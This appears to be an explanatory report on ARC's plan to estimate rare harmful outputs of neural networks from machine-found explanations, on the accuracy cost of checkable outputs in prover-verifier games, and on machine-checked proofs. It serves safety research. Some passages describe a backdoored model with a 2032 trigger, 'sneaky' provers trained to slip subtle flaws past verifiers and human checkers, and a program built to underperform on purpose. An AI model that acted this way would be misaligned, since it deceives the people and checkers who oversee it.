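# The trade-off between checkability and accuracy in AI-generated explanations of neural networks

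## Estimating rare behaviour from explanations nobody reads

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure or can read it off the weights of a large model. Engineers find out how often a language model answers a certain kind of question correctly by running it on many such questions and counting the correct answers. Counting works badly for behaviour that almost never happens, which includes some of the behaviour that matters most for safety.

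The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works mostly on theory, wants to use machines to find a description of the structure inside a network, then calculate from it how often a rare behaviour would occur. No human has to understand the description, and ARC is relying on this to make the task feasible. But if nobody reads the description, its errors could go unnoticed. A person or a machine may have to check it, and making it checkable may make it less accurate. Language models trained to write solutions that a weaker model could verify have solved fewer problems than models trained only to be correct. It is unclear whether machine-found explanations of networks lose accuracy in the same way, and how much that would hinder ARC's programme.

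### Why counting fails

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formulated the problem in the way that later work uses. Given a model M, an input distribution D, and a yes-or-no property C of the output, with C = 1 when the output is harmful, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

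To estimate the probability p of a harmful output by sampling, we draw n inputs, run the model on each, and divide the number of harmful outputs by n. Suppose p is 10⁻¹² and we run the model a billion times. The chance of seeing no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 99.9%, so the estimate is zero in about 999 attempts out of a thousand. In the remaining attempt it is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too high. If we see no harmful output in a billion runs, we can conclude only that p is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a perfectly safe model would give the same result. An estimate good to within about 10% needs roughly a hundred harmful outputs, which takes roughly 100/p runs, or 10¹⁴ here.

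Probabilities this small matter because people use the models so often. At a million queries a day, a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶ turns up once a day on average, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put use at billions of queries a day. They also measured how much a single test run misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and drew 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully; over 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The arithmetic is the same as in Wu and Hilton's work, although the randomness here is in the model's choice of words for a fixed request and theirs is in the inputs.

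Rare failures can also become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year 2032 has arrived and behaves well as long as it hasn't. In 2032, this trigger would fire all the time. Before then, testers could feed the model newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may detect the inconsistencies. They could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination is convincing. The trigger would then fire with some tiny probability on the resulting distribution of inputs, and a good estimator would estimate that probability without anyone having to produce a convincing article.

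A tester can also use importance sampling, which means drawing from a distribution in which the harmful event is more frequent, then correcting each result by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and new distributions. Angell and colleagues did this with a deliberately unsafe version of each model and matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method still has to find some harmful cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several estimators on small language models, with target outputs whose probabilities ran from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. For the rarest targets, the methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero, just as plain sampling would. Hilton mentions a harder case from cryptography, a trigger that fires only on inputs that a hash function maps to a long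 string of zeros. The hash is quick to compute, but no known method finds such an input quickly.

### Three conditions at one in a million

A toy example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows most clearly what knowledge of structure can add. The property C is now a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each output of the model as catastrophic or not. It may run far more slowly than the model, so developers can't simply apply it to every output the model produces in use. Suppose someone inspects the detector and finds that it outputs 1 only when three conditions, P₁, P₂ and P₃, all hold. Suppose also that the structure of the model and of the input distribution shows that the three are independent and that each holds with probability one in a million.

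The probability of catastrophe is then the product, 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million, a million for each. These are rough figures that allow for about one occurrence of each event. More precision would require more runs for both methods, but the ratio between them would stay above a hundred billion. If the conditions have structure of their own, the second method needs even fewer runs. ARC's earlier *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which twenty features are each active one time in a hundred. The product of their probabilities is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

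Almost all of this gain depends on the conditions being independent. The three million samples would reveal some violations. If the conditions always occurred together, for example, the few inputs that satisfied P₁ would also satisfy P₂ and P₃. But a weaker dependence would not show up. If P₁ raised the chance of P₂ from one in a million to one in a thousand, and P₃ were independent of both, the true probability would be 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times the estimate. Three million samples would contain about three inputs that satisfy P₁, and almost certainly none of those would satisfy P₂ as well. The samples would then look the same as if the conditions were independent, so anyone who uses the estimate has to trust the explanation's claim that they are.

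### The explanation and the estimator

In ARC's scheme, that description is the explanation, written π. It is a formal object that records structure in the network, and in the general case it is just a string of bits. A fixed algorithm, the estimator, takes the weights, the explanation and a tolerance, and returns a number. The tolerance sets how long the estimator may run and how large its error may be.

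*Competing with sampling* uses a small logic circuit to show how an explanation can help an estimator. The circuit outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) are both true, and each input is a fair coin flip. Without an explanation, the estimator treats the two halves as independent and multiplies 1/4 by 1/4, giving a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both halves. An explanation that points out the shared input lets the estimator correct the error without running the circuit.

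ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen. Suppose the explanation implies an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, and the estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because it includes the hundred known outputs but leaves the estimate for all other inputs at 0. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, the explanation has to include the reason. The rule matters for cases like the model with the 2032 trigger, where behaviour on observed inputs is a poor guide to behaviour on unobserved ones. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computation (the matching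 sampling principle). It expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes how the pieces should eventually fit together. Developers would monitor a model's training, record each structure as it appears in the weights, and convert the record into an explanation. The estimator would use this explanation to calculate a probability of catastrophe, which training would then reduce. Nobody is close to doing this for a large model. In 2025 Hilton said that ARC had not demonstrated its principle on realistic language models, where the black-box sampling methods still did better. Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director the following year, and in the discussion under the post announcing his return (Christiano, 2026, *Returning to ARC*), ARC wrote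 that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

### Why the explanation need not be readable

A person can grasp a conjunction of three conditions, but ARC doesn't expect the structure of real networks to be that easy to understand. It allows the explanation to be as large as the network and says it "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Most research on the insides of neural networks aims to give people a partial understanding, whereas ARC wants a complete explanation that only an algorithm has to use. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for such an object, which in practice might be something like a matrix decomposition. It counts as an explanation only in the sense that it makes deductive estimates possible.

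A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what this would mean for a program that plays chess. ARC replied that the explanation should let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out, but would not let anyone teach a human the rules of chess. If the program were built to play badly on purpose in certain situations, the estimated chance of winning would drop in those situations, though no output would describe the behaviour in words.

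Christiano argued earlier, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, that finding an explanation humans can follow is probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. Researchers who study the insides of networks often want explanations that are small or comprehensible, and each requirement rules out candidates. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output. One might hope to explain this correlation with at most 175 billion numbers. An explanation of that size would be far too long for a person to read, but small enough that a computer could search for it alongside the model's training.

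Christiano did not think the size limit would always hold. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a statistical regularity may come from a moving pattern that takes more bits to describe than the rules do. But such a pattern matters only if it arises often from random starting positions, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. The standard for these explanations is stricter in one respect, since an explanation that satisfies human intuition may still not be a valid argument in the formal sense that ARC needs. How hard the search will be is still unknown. In 2026 Christiano gave "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training.

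### The worry about checking

An explanation is *checkable* for a given checker if that checker accepts correct explanations and rejects incorrect ones, including any made to deceive it. It is *legible* if a human can do the checking, usually in limited time. It is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the network produces its behaviour. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an explanation made of 175 billion numbers might be faithful and checkable by an algorithm but not legible, because no person could understand it.

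The worry then runs as follows.

1. **Explanations found by optimization must be checked before anyone trusts them.** A search keeps whatever scores well, and a false claim of independence can score well, as the three conditions showed. The danger grows when developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, because a model on which the estimate errs low will pass. ARC disputes the premise. In *Competing with sampling* it argues that an explanation built up during training needs no separate verification if the method that produces it is accurate on average. A version with verification would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network's weights, which ARC does not expect to be affordable. "Checking an explanation by algorithm instead of by reading" tests this premise.

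2. **The checker is weaker than the search.** For a human faced with an object the size of a language model this is plainly true. It is less plain for an algorithm. Christiano's argument that finding explanations is a well-posed search problem assumes a formal verifier that is easy to run, and many problems have solutions that are far easier to check than to find. "Whether the cost carries over from answers to explanations" tests this premise.

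3. **Demanding checkability costs accuracy.** If the most accurate explanation is one that the checker cannot confirm, the search has to settle for another. The accuracy lost in this way is the legibility tax. "What checkability cost in prover-verifier games" tests the premise for written solutions. For explanations of networks the evidence is in "Proofs about networks: cheaper to check, weaker in what they guarantee" and "How much behaviour human-readable explanations leave out".

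4. **Part of the programme's advantage over sampling therefore disappears.** How large a part depends on what the explanation loses. With a lead of a hundred billion, as in the toy example, a tenfold increase in running time would hardly matter. The loss of the one fact that ties P₁ to P₂ would put the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, however long the estimator ran. "How much of the advantage would be lost" tests this step against the gains that researchers have measured so far.

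## What checkability cost in prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured the legibility tax on grade-school arithmetic word problems. They trained one language model only to reach the right answer, and another to reach it in a form that a much smaller model could check. The first solved about 80% of the test problems and the second about 60%. This gap is the main evidence that demanding checkability reduces accuracy. The two models also differed in several other ways, and how strongly the gap supports this conclusion depends on those differences.

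Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, introduced the phrase "legibility tax", but the word "tax" comes from an earlier post, Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The post defines a performance tax as the drop in a model's score on some capability when developers make the model more aligned, so that it behaves more as people intend. It also suggests measuring this tax in computation. If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when developers run it twice on every question and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

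### A verifier that commits first

The training method grew out of a game for yes-or-no questions that Anil, Zhang and colleagues devised in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A prover sees the question and sends a single message. A weaker verifier reads the question and the message, then answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whatever the right answer is. The two therefore have the same goal when the right answer is yes, but the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier when it is no.

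A good verifier in this game has two properties, both taken from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. It is complete if some prover can always get it to answer "yes" when that is right, and sound if no prover can get it to answer "yes" when that is wrong. A verifier needs both, since it could be complete by always answering "yes" or sound by always answering "no", and would be useless either way.

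Whether play settles on a complete and sound verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the verifier sees the question. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in the messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry none. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses a strategy, it can always give that question's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first and sees the question only afterwards, the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. This is because the verifier has to choose a rule that will withstand a prover optimized against it.

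"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" tested prover-verifier training on a small visual task in which the verifier could inspect only part of an image and needed the prover's message to know where to look for a coloured plus sign. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimizing the messages to make it answer "yes". Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 99% or above. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover had a precision of zero on the same test.

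This game could not have revealed a legibility tax, because the prover always argued for "yes". It never had to work out an answer, so there was no accuracy for legibility to reduce.

### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover a harder job. It receives a word problem x and writes a solution π(x), a series of steps ending in a number. The verifier v reads the problem and the solution and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. A solution counts as correct if its final number matches the known answer. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

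- **Completeness.** For every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and the verifier accepts it, so v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness.** For every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if π′(x) is incorrect then the verifier rejects it, so v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

This form of completeness requires correct answers, so a prover that gets one problem wrong fails the condition, even if all its correct solutions are easy to check. Soundness covers only provers of the same size and design as the helpful one, trained with the same algorithms. The researchers reasoned that a user needs protection from the kind of model that is answering the questions. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so they looked for a prover that was usually right, a verifier that usually accepted its correct solutions, and few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

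They also proved that the stable outcomes of their game, with the verifier committing first, are the ones that satisfy both conditions. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but no language model can represent every such function. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the earlier guarantee for yes-or-no questions also depends on restricting each player's strategies. When they relaxed those restrictions, they constructed a problem for which reaching a stable outcome was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. The theory motivates the training method, but only experiments can establish whether the resulting solutions are checkable.

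### The training rounds and the reward

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation that goes into a model's initial training on text. The problems came from a standard set of school maths questions, enlarged with 100,000 synthetic ones. All of them had known answers, which the method requires. Half of the problems went to the verifier and half to the prover, and training alternated between them:

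1. The verifier trains on solutions marked correct or incorrect, and learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round these solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which now stays fixed. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role the prompt asks for a subtle flaw, and the reward goes to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
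3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The next verifier is thus trained on tricks that fooled the previous one. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps before its incorrect solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.

The exact reward affects the legibility tax. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get V′. In the helpful role, a solution with V′ above zero gets a reward of V′ if it is correct and −V′ if it is incorrect. A solution with V′ at or below zero gets −1, whether or not it is correct.

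Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 1.0. If the first is correct, it earns 1.0; if the second is incorrect, it loses 0.2; and if the third is correct, it loses 1.0. A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing therefore does worse than an incorrect one that it finds slightly convincing. But the theory requires every correct solution in the helpful role to earn more than every incorrect one.

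Kirchner and colleagues broke this rule to put convincingness first. They had also tried a reward that followed it, which gave correct solutions the verifier's score and incorrect ones a fixed penalty. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly diverged in style, so a verifier could tell them apart by surface features without checking any arithmetic, and the sneaky prover's task did not get steadily harder from round to round. The reward that worked best for legibility sometimes penalized correct answers. This choice of reward may explain some of the lost accuracy, although the experiments do not isolate its effect.

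### Eighty per cent against sixty

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with rewards only for correct final answers. They plot the resulting accuracies but don't state the numbers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports them as 80% with correctness training alone and 60% with checkability training. According to OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness training. Together, these figures put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

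The model trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions as training went on, and began solving each problem in several ways within one solution. Late in training, its solutions were mostly unintelligible but still ended in the right number. After 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

The comparison is between two end points, so the shape of the trade-off between them is unknown. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training sooner and taken a less accurate but more legible model, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. If an early version had solved 65% of the problems as legibly as the checkable prover, most of the loss in accuracy would remain, but checkability training would have gained nothing over stopping early. If the correctness-only model became hard to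 read as soon as training began, the checkable prover's legibility would be due entirely to the game.

Part of the gap may also come from using one model as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with a different prompt for each role. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training for the sneaky role interfered. But its accuracy improved from round to round, so the gap was narrowing as training continued. The experiments don't show where the gap would have settled with separate networks and more rounds.

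### What people could check in 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for people, so the researchers also tested people. They asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two stages of training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem and model, the contractors saw up to one correct and one incorrect solution. After leaving out four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

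The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only model's heavily optimized solutions, which also took them longer to judge. Their performance declined most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user would most need to catch mistakes. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the starting model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training used no human judgments, so making solutions legible to a small model had also made them legible to people.

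This result covers only ordinary mistakes, because the incorrect solutions in the main study came from the helpful prover, which was rewarded for correct answers. A sound checker must also reject solutions written to deceive it, and the only evidence on how well people do this comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". In the pilot, ten contractors had up to one minute to judge each sneaky solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice could have raised their later scores or fatigue lowered them.

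In the pilot, the contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The researchers count this as a kind of success, because the flaws had become subtler and such solutions could help train models that find errors. But if the decline was real, the same training that made honest solutions easier to check also made the prover's deceptions harder for people to catch. In exchange for the twenty points of accuracy, the training produced a more robust verifier and solutions in which people could spot accidental errors. It may not have produced legibility in the full sense, which includes resistance to deception.

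### The size of the verifier

Checkability training worked only with verifiers in a certain size range. When the verifier had from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, training went much the same way. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the resulting provers were inaccurate and hard to read. In a sample from that run, the problem asks for a man's age, and the correct answer is 45. The solution opens with a long preamble about defining useful concepts and concludes that the answer is 385 dollars.

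Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The human judgments of these solutions come from the flawed pilot, though the researchers also print a degenerate sample. The researchers suggest that a prover similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed the runs at both extremes.

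Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to deceive. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, to attack verifiers from each round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 10⁻² of the prover's compute, while some attacks on verifiers with 10⁻³ kept succeeding until the fifth round. The researchers note that these attacks were far from exhaustive.

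People will be the weak checkers of more capable models, so it would be useful to know how the loss of accuracy grows as the checker gets weaker relative to the prover. These results show only roughly constant behaviour over a sixteenfold range of verifier sizes, with a breakdown somewhere below that range. A side experiment that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score did find that provers reached higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers. That fits the idea that a prover loses less accuracy with a stronger checker, but the human judgments in that experiment, also from the pilot, showed no significant gain in legibility.

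### Solving in one text and proving in another

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions checkable. When a language model writes out its steps, it uses the earlier ones to work out the later ones. In their game, the same text also had to persuade the verifier, so training that changed how the text read also affected how the model solved the problem. They proposed having one model solve the problem without having to make its work readable, and another turn the result into a readable justification.

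Kim and Lee built such a system. They first changed the definition of completeness, which no longer requires the prover to be correct, only that the verifier accept correct solutions. A prover can then be checkable even if it is often wrong, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers. They trained a solver for accuracy alone and froze it. A translator then rewrote the solver's text for the verifier, with the problem also as input. As in the original game, the translator had two roles. Training rewarded the faithful translator for convincing solutions that kept the solver's answer. It rewarded the sneaky translator, which also received the true answer, for convincing solutions with a wrong answer.

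The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, and the verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 9.6% before training, and the trained solver scored 57.0%. After translation the score was 56.9%, one problem fewer. A prover trained in the ordinary game, where a single text has to be both correct and easy to check, scored 22.3%.

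The score of 56.9% is not very impressive, because the translator had little chance to lose accuracy. Its prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did in 99.8% of test cases. Copying the solver's text unchanged would have scored 57.0%. The experiment shows a way to protect accuracy, but it removes the legibility tax only if the translations are easier to check than the originals, and there is little evidence that they are.

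Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. Both results are encouraging, but Kim and Lee give no test-set figures for how often the verifier accepted correct translations and rejected incorrect ones. These figures matter because the solver is wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that keeps the solver's wrong answers must write up wrong solutions.

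One of the paper's samples shows the difficulty. A librarian records 42 borrowed books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The faithful translation from the final round includes the calculation 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer 168, omitting the step that adds 42 and 126. The sneaky translation from the same round differs only in its last line, which gives the answer 126. To know which is right, a reader has to supply the missing addition, which the longer translation from before training had included. One sample proves little about the average, but it shows that shorter text is not always easier to check.

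"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. The translation must end in the same answer as the solver's text, but the translator could ignore the solver's reasoning and write a different proof. That would be acceptable for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the answer was found.

The ordinary game's score of 22.3% should also be interpreted with caution. This result comes closest to replicating OpenAI's, but the loss of accuracy was much larger. The ordinary prover made about 27% of the improvement that the solver made, while OpenAI's prover made half. But Kim and Lee changed several parts of the method, including the learning algorithm, the verifier's training objective, the reward scaling and the prompts. They also gave the sneaky prover the true answers, because training was too slow otherwise. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters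 as the prover, a far smaller gap than the thousandfold difference in compute at OpenAI. Training stopped at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Some of the difference between 22.3% and 57.0% may therefore be due to this version of the game and these small models.

Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover had to begin its proof at once, with no private reasoning, and that this "could have been another main cause of the legibility tax". Their translator, by contrast, started from a finished solution. An experiment to separate the two explanations would let a single model think before it writes the proof, and apply the verifier's reward only to the proof. If that model matched the solver, a second model would be unnecessary. Kim and Lee leave this experiment to future work.

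### Other measures of the same trade-off

Researchers have since looked for the trade-off without an adversarial game. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of reasoning puzzle. They deleted the answer from each model's written reasoning and asked a strong model, GPT-4o mini, to guess it from the rest, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two guesses agreed. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model for correct answers alone, its reasoning became less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks.

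They then added one reward for sufficiency and another for reasoning that the model's answer depended on. The model scored higher on both properties and was as accurate as with training for correctness alone. This result counts against the idea that two goals for one text always compete.

This demanded much less of the model than a prover-verifier game does, however. The checker was more capable than the model it was checking, and no prover was trying to deceive it. Reasoning could pass even when both guesses agreed on a wrong answer. On many of the puzzles, the model also learned to answer about as well without writing any reasoning, so changes to the text could lower its accuracy only a little. The result suggests that a model can be made to write out enough of its reasoning for a capable reader with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose in satisfying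 a weak checker that must also withstand deception.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 solutions from 12 openly available models. They gave the opening parts of correct solutions to two much smaller models, which served as weak readers, and recorded how often these could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write solutions that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve at 81%, ranked second to last in helpfulness.

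The pattern depends heavily on a few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate, at 70%, and its solutions helped the small models most. In Roytburg and colleagues' overall rankings, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, and it rises to about +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models. The twelve models also differ in their designers, data and training, any of which could affect how they write, so this weak correlation is poor evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness.

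Their test of error-finding is closer to what a verifier does. A small model had to pick out naturally occurring wrong solutions to maths problems, and was scored on a scale where 1 means it flagged every wrong solution and no correct one. It scored 0.85 on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, 0.80 on those from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 on those from GPT-OSS-120B. Highly accurate models can thus differ widely in how easy their mistakes are to find, even though their developers were not optimizing for that. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or a "consequence of under-optimization", but their data are not enough to tell.

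### How much of the tax is inherent

A system with a separate solver can always give the solver's answer, so checkability need not lower the accuracy of its answers. Any drawback must lie elsewhere, such as in the extra computation the translator needs to write a second text for every problem. On Leike's measure this extra work is a tax, but probably a modest one here, since the solver and translator are the same size and have the same length limit.

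The more serious loss is in coverage, the share of correct answers that the verifier can confirm. Suppose the verifier accepted only 40% of Kim and Lee's correct translations. The system would still score 56.9%, but a user who relied only on confirmed answers would have correct answers to about 23% of the problems, roughly what the ordinary prover achieved before any checking. The accuracy score would be the same if the verifier confirmed nearly everything. Anyone measuring the tax on a separated system therefore has to report both accuracy and coverage, along with how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

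For school arithmetic, the loss of coverage should be small, because every problem has a short solution that a person can check in under a minute, and finding the answer doesn't require text that nobody can follow. Most of the twenty points lost in the original experiment therefore seem to come from the training, in which one text served as both working space and proof, one network played both the helpful and sneaky roles, and the reward penalized correct answers that failed to convince. This is a judgment based on how the experiments worked, since no one has yet varied these features one at a time on the original models.

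The loss of accuracy seems inherent when a correct answer has no proof that the checker can follow. This may be why the runs with the smallest verifier failed, though poor settings could also explain it. What a checker can confirm depends on the rules of the exchange as well as on its ability. In the theory that Hammond and Adam-Day build on, a verifier that receives one message can confirm answers that have short written proofs, while a verifier that can ask a series of questions can confirm answers to a much larger class of problems, including many for which no short proof is known. Kirchner and colleagues allowed only one message. Rewriting a solution cannot help if there is no proof the checker can follow, and it is an open question whether explanations of networks have a checkable form that a translator could produce.

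## Whether the cost carries over from answers to explanations

Whether explanations of networks have such a form depends partly on the checker. The prover-verifier experiments used a small trained model as the checker and then tested the results on people. The checker could also be a fixed algorithm. In 2026, AI companies used one to check proofs millions of lines long.

### Three kinds of checker

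A fixed algorithm applies rules that people wrote in advance. Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, work this way. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by those rules. If the rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, it rejects every invalid proof, whoever wrote it.

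A trained model, such as the verifier in a prover-verifier game, learns from examples to tell good solutions from bad ones. Researchers can test how well it resists deception only by attacking it, and an untried attack may still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues consider perfect robustness unrealistic for both models and people. A human checker can notice that a problem makes no sense, which a kernel can't, but people read slowly and get tired.

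A checker that is weaker than the search could force a prover to give up accuracy if it can't follow every correct argument, as may happen with a small language model or a hurried reader. The Lean kernel is weaker in that it can't find proofs, but it can check a proof of any length, given enough time and memory, because it checks one step at a time. With a checker that can follow everything, the prover has to write out every step but doesn't have to settle for a different answer.

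### Proofs that only a machine has checked in full

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Human checking worked but was slow, and a reviewer's question exposed a gap in Wiles's first version two months into the review. The repair took about a year. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics it builds on.

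According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it. The agents did make mistakes. On the third day, one based its plan on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and dropped the plan when another agent pointed out the error. Agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

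These checks by trained models saved effort, but the theorem doesn't depend on them, because the kernel would have rejected a proof of a false statement. Anthropic also published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning and noted that it had not independently verified the mathematics in them. The formal proof doesn't depend on the excerpts either, so this verification wasn't necessary.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor,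 but 34 were noteworthy departures from the record that they had to resolve. On the project's site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem led the team to take another route. In this case Lean's checker was stricter than the human readers had been, and the proof it checked was more accurate than the one written for people.

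### What a simpler proof gives up

Neither of these projects weakened its theorem to make the proof checkable. A third result from 2026 did involve a small loss. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for the problem needs time 2ᶜⁿ. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that an AI model had discovered. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × (log log n)/√(log n). Since the fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

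Both companies also produced Lean proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

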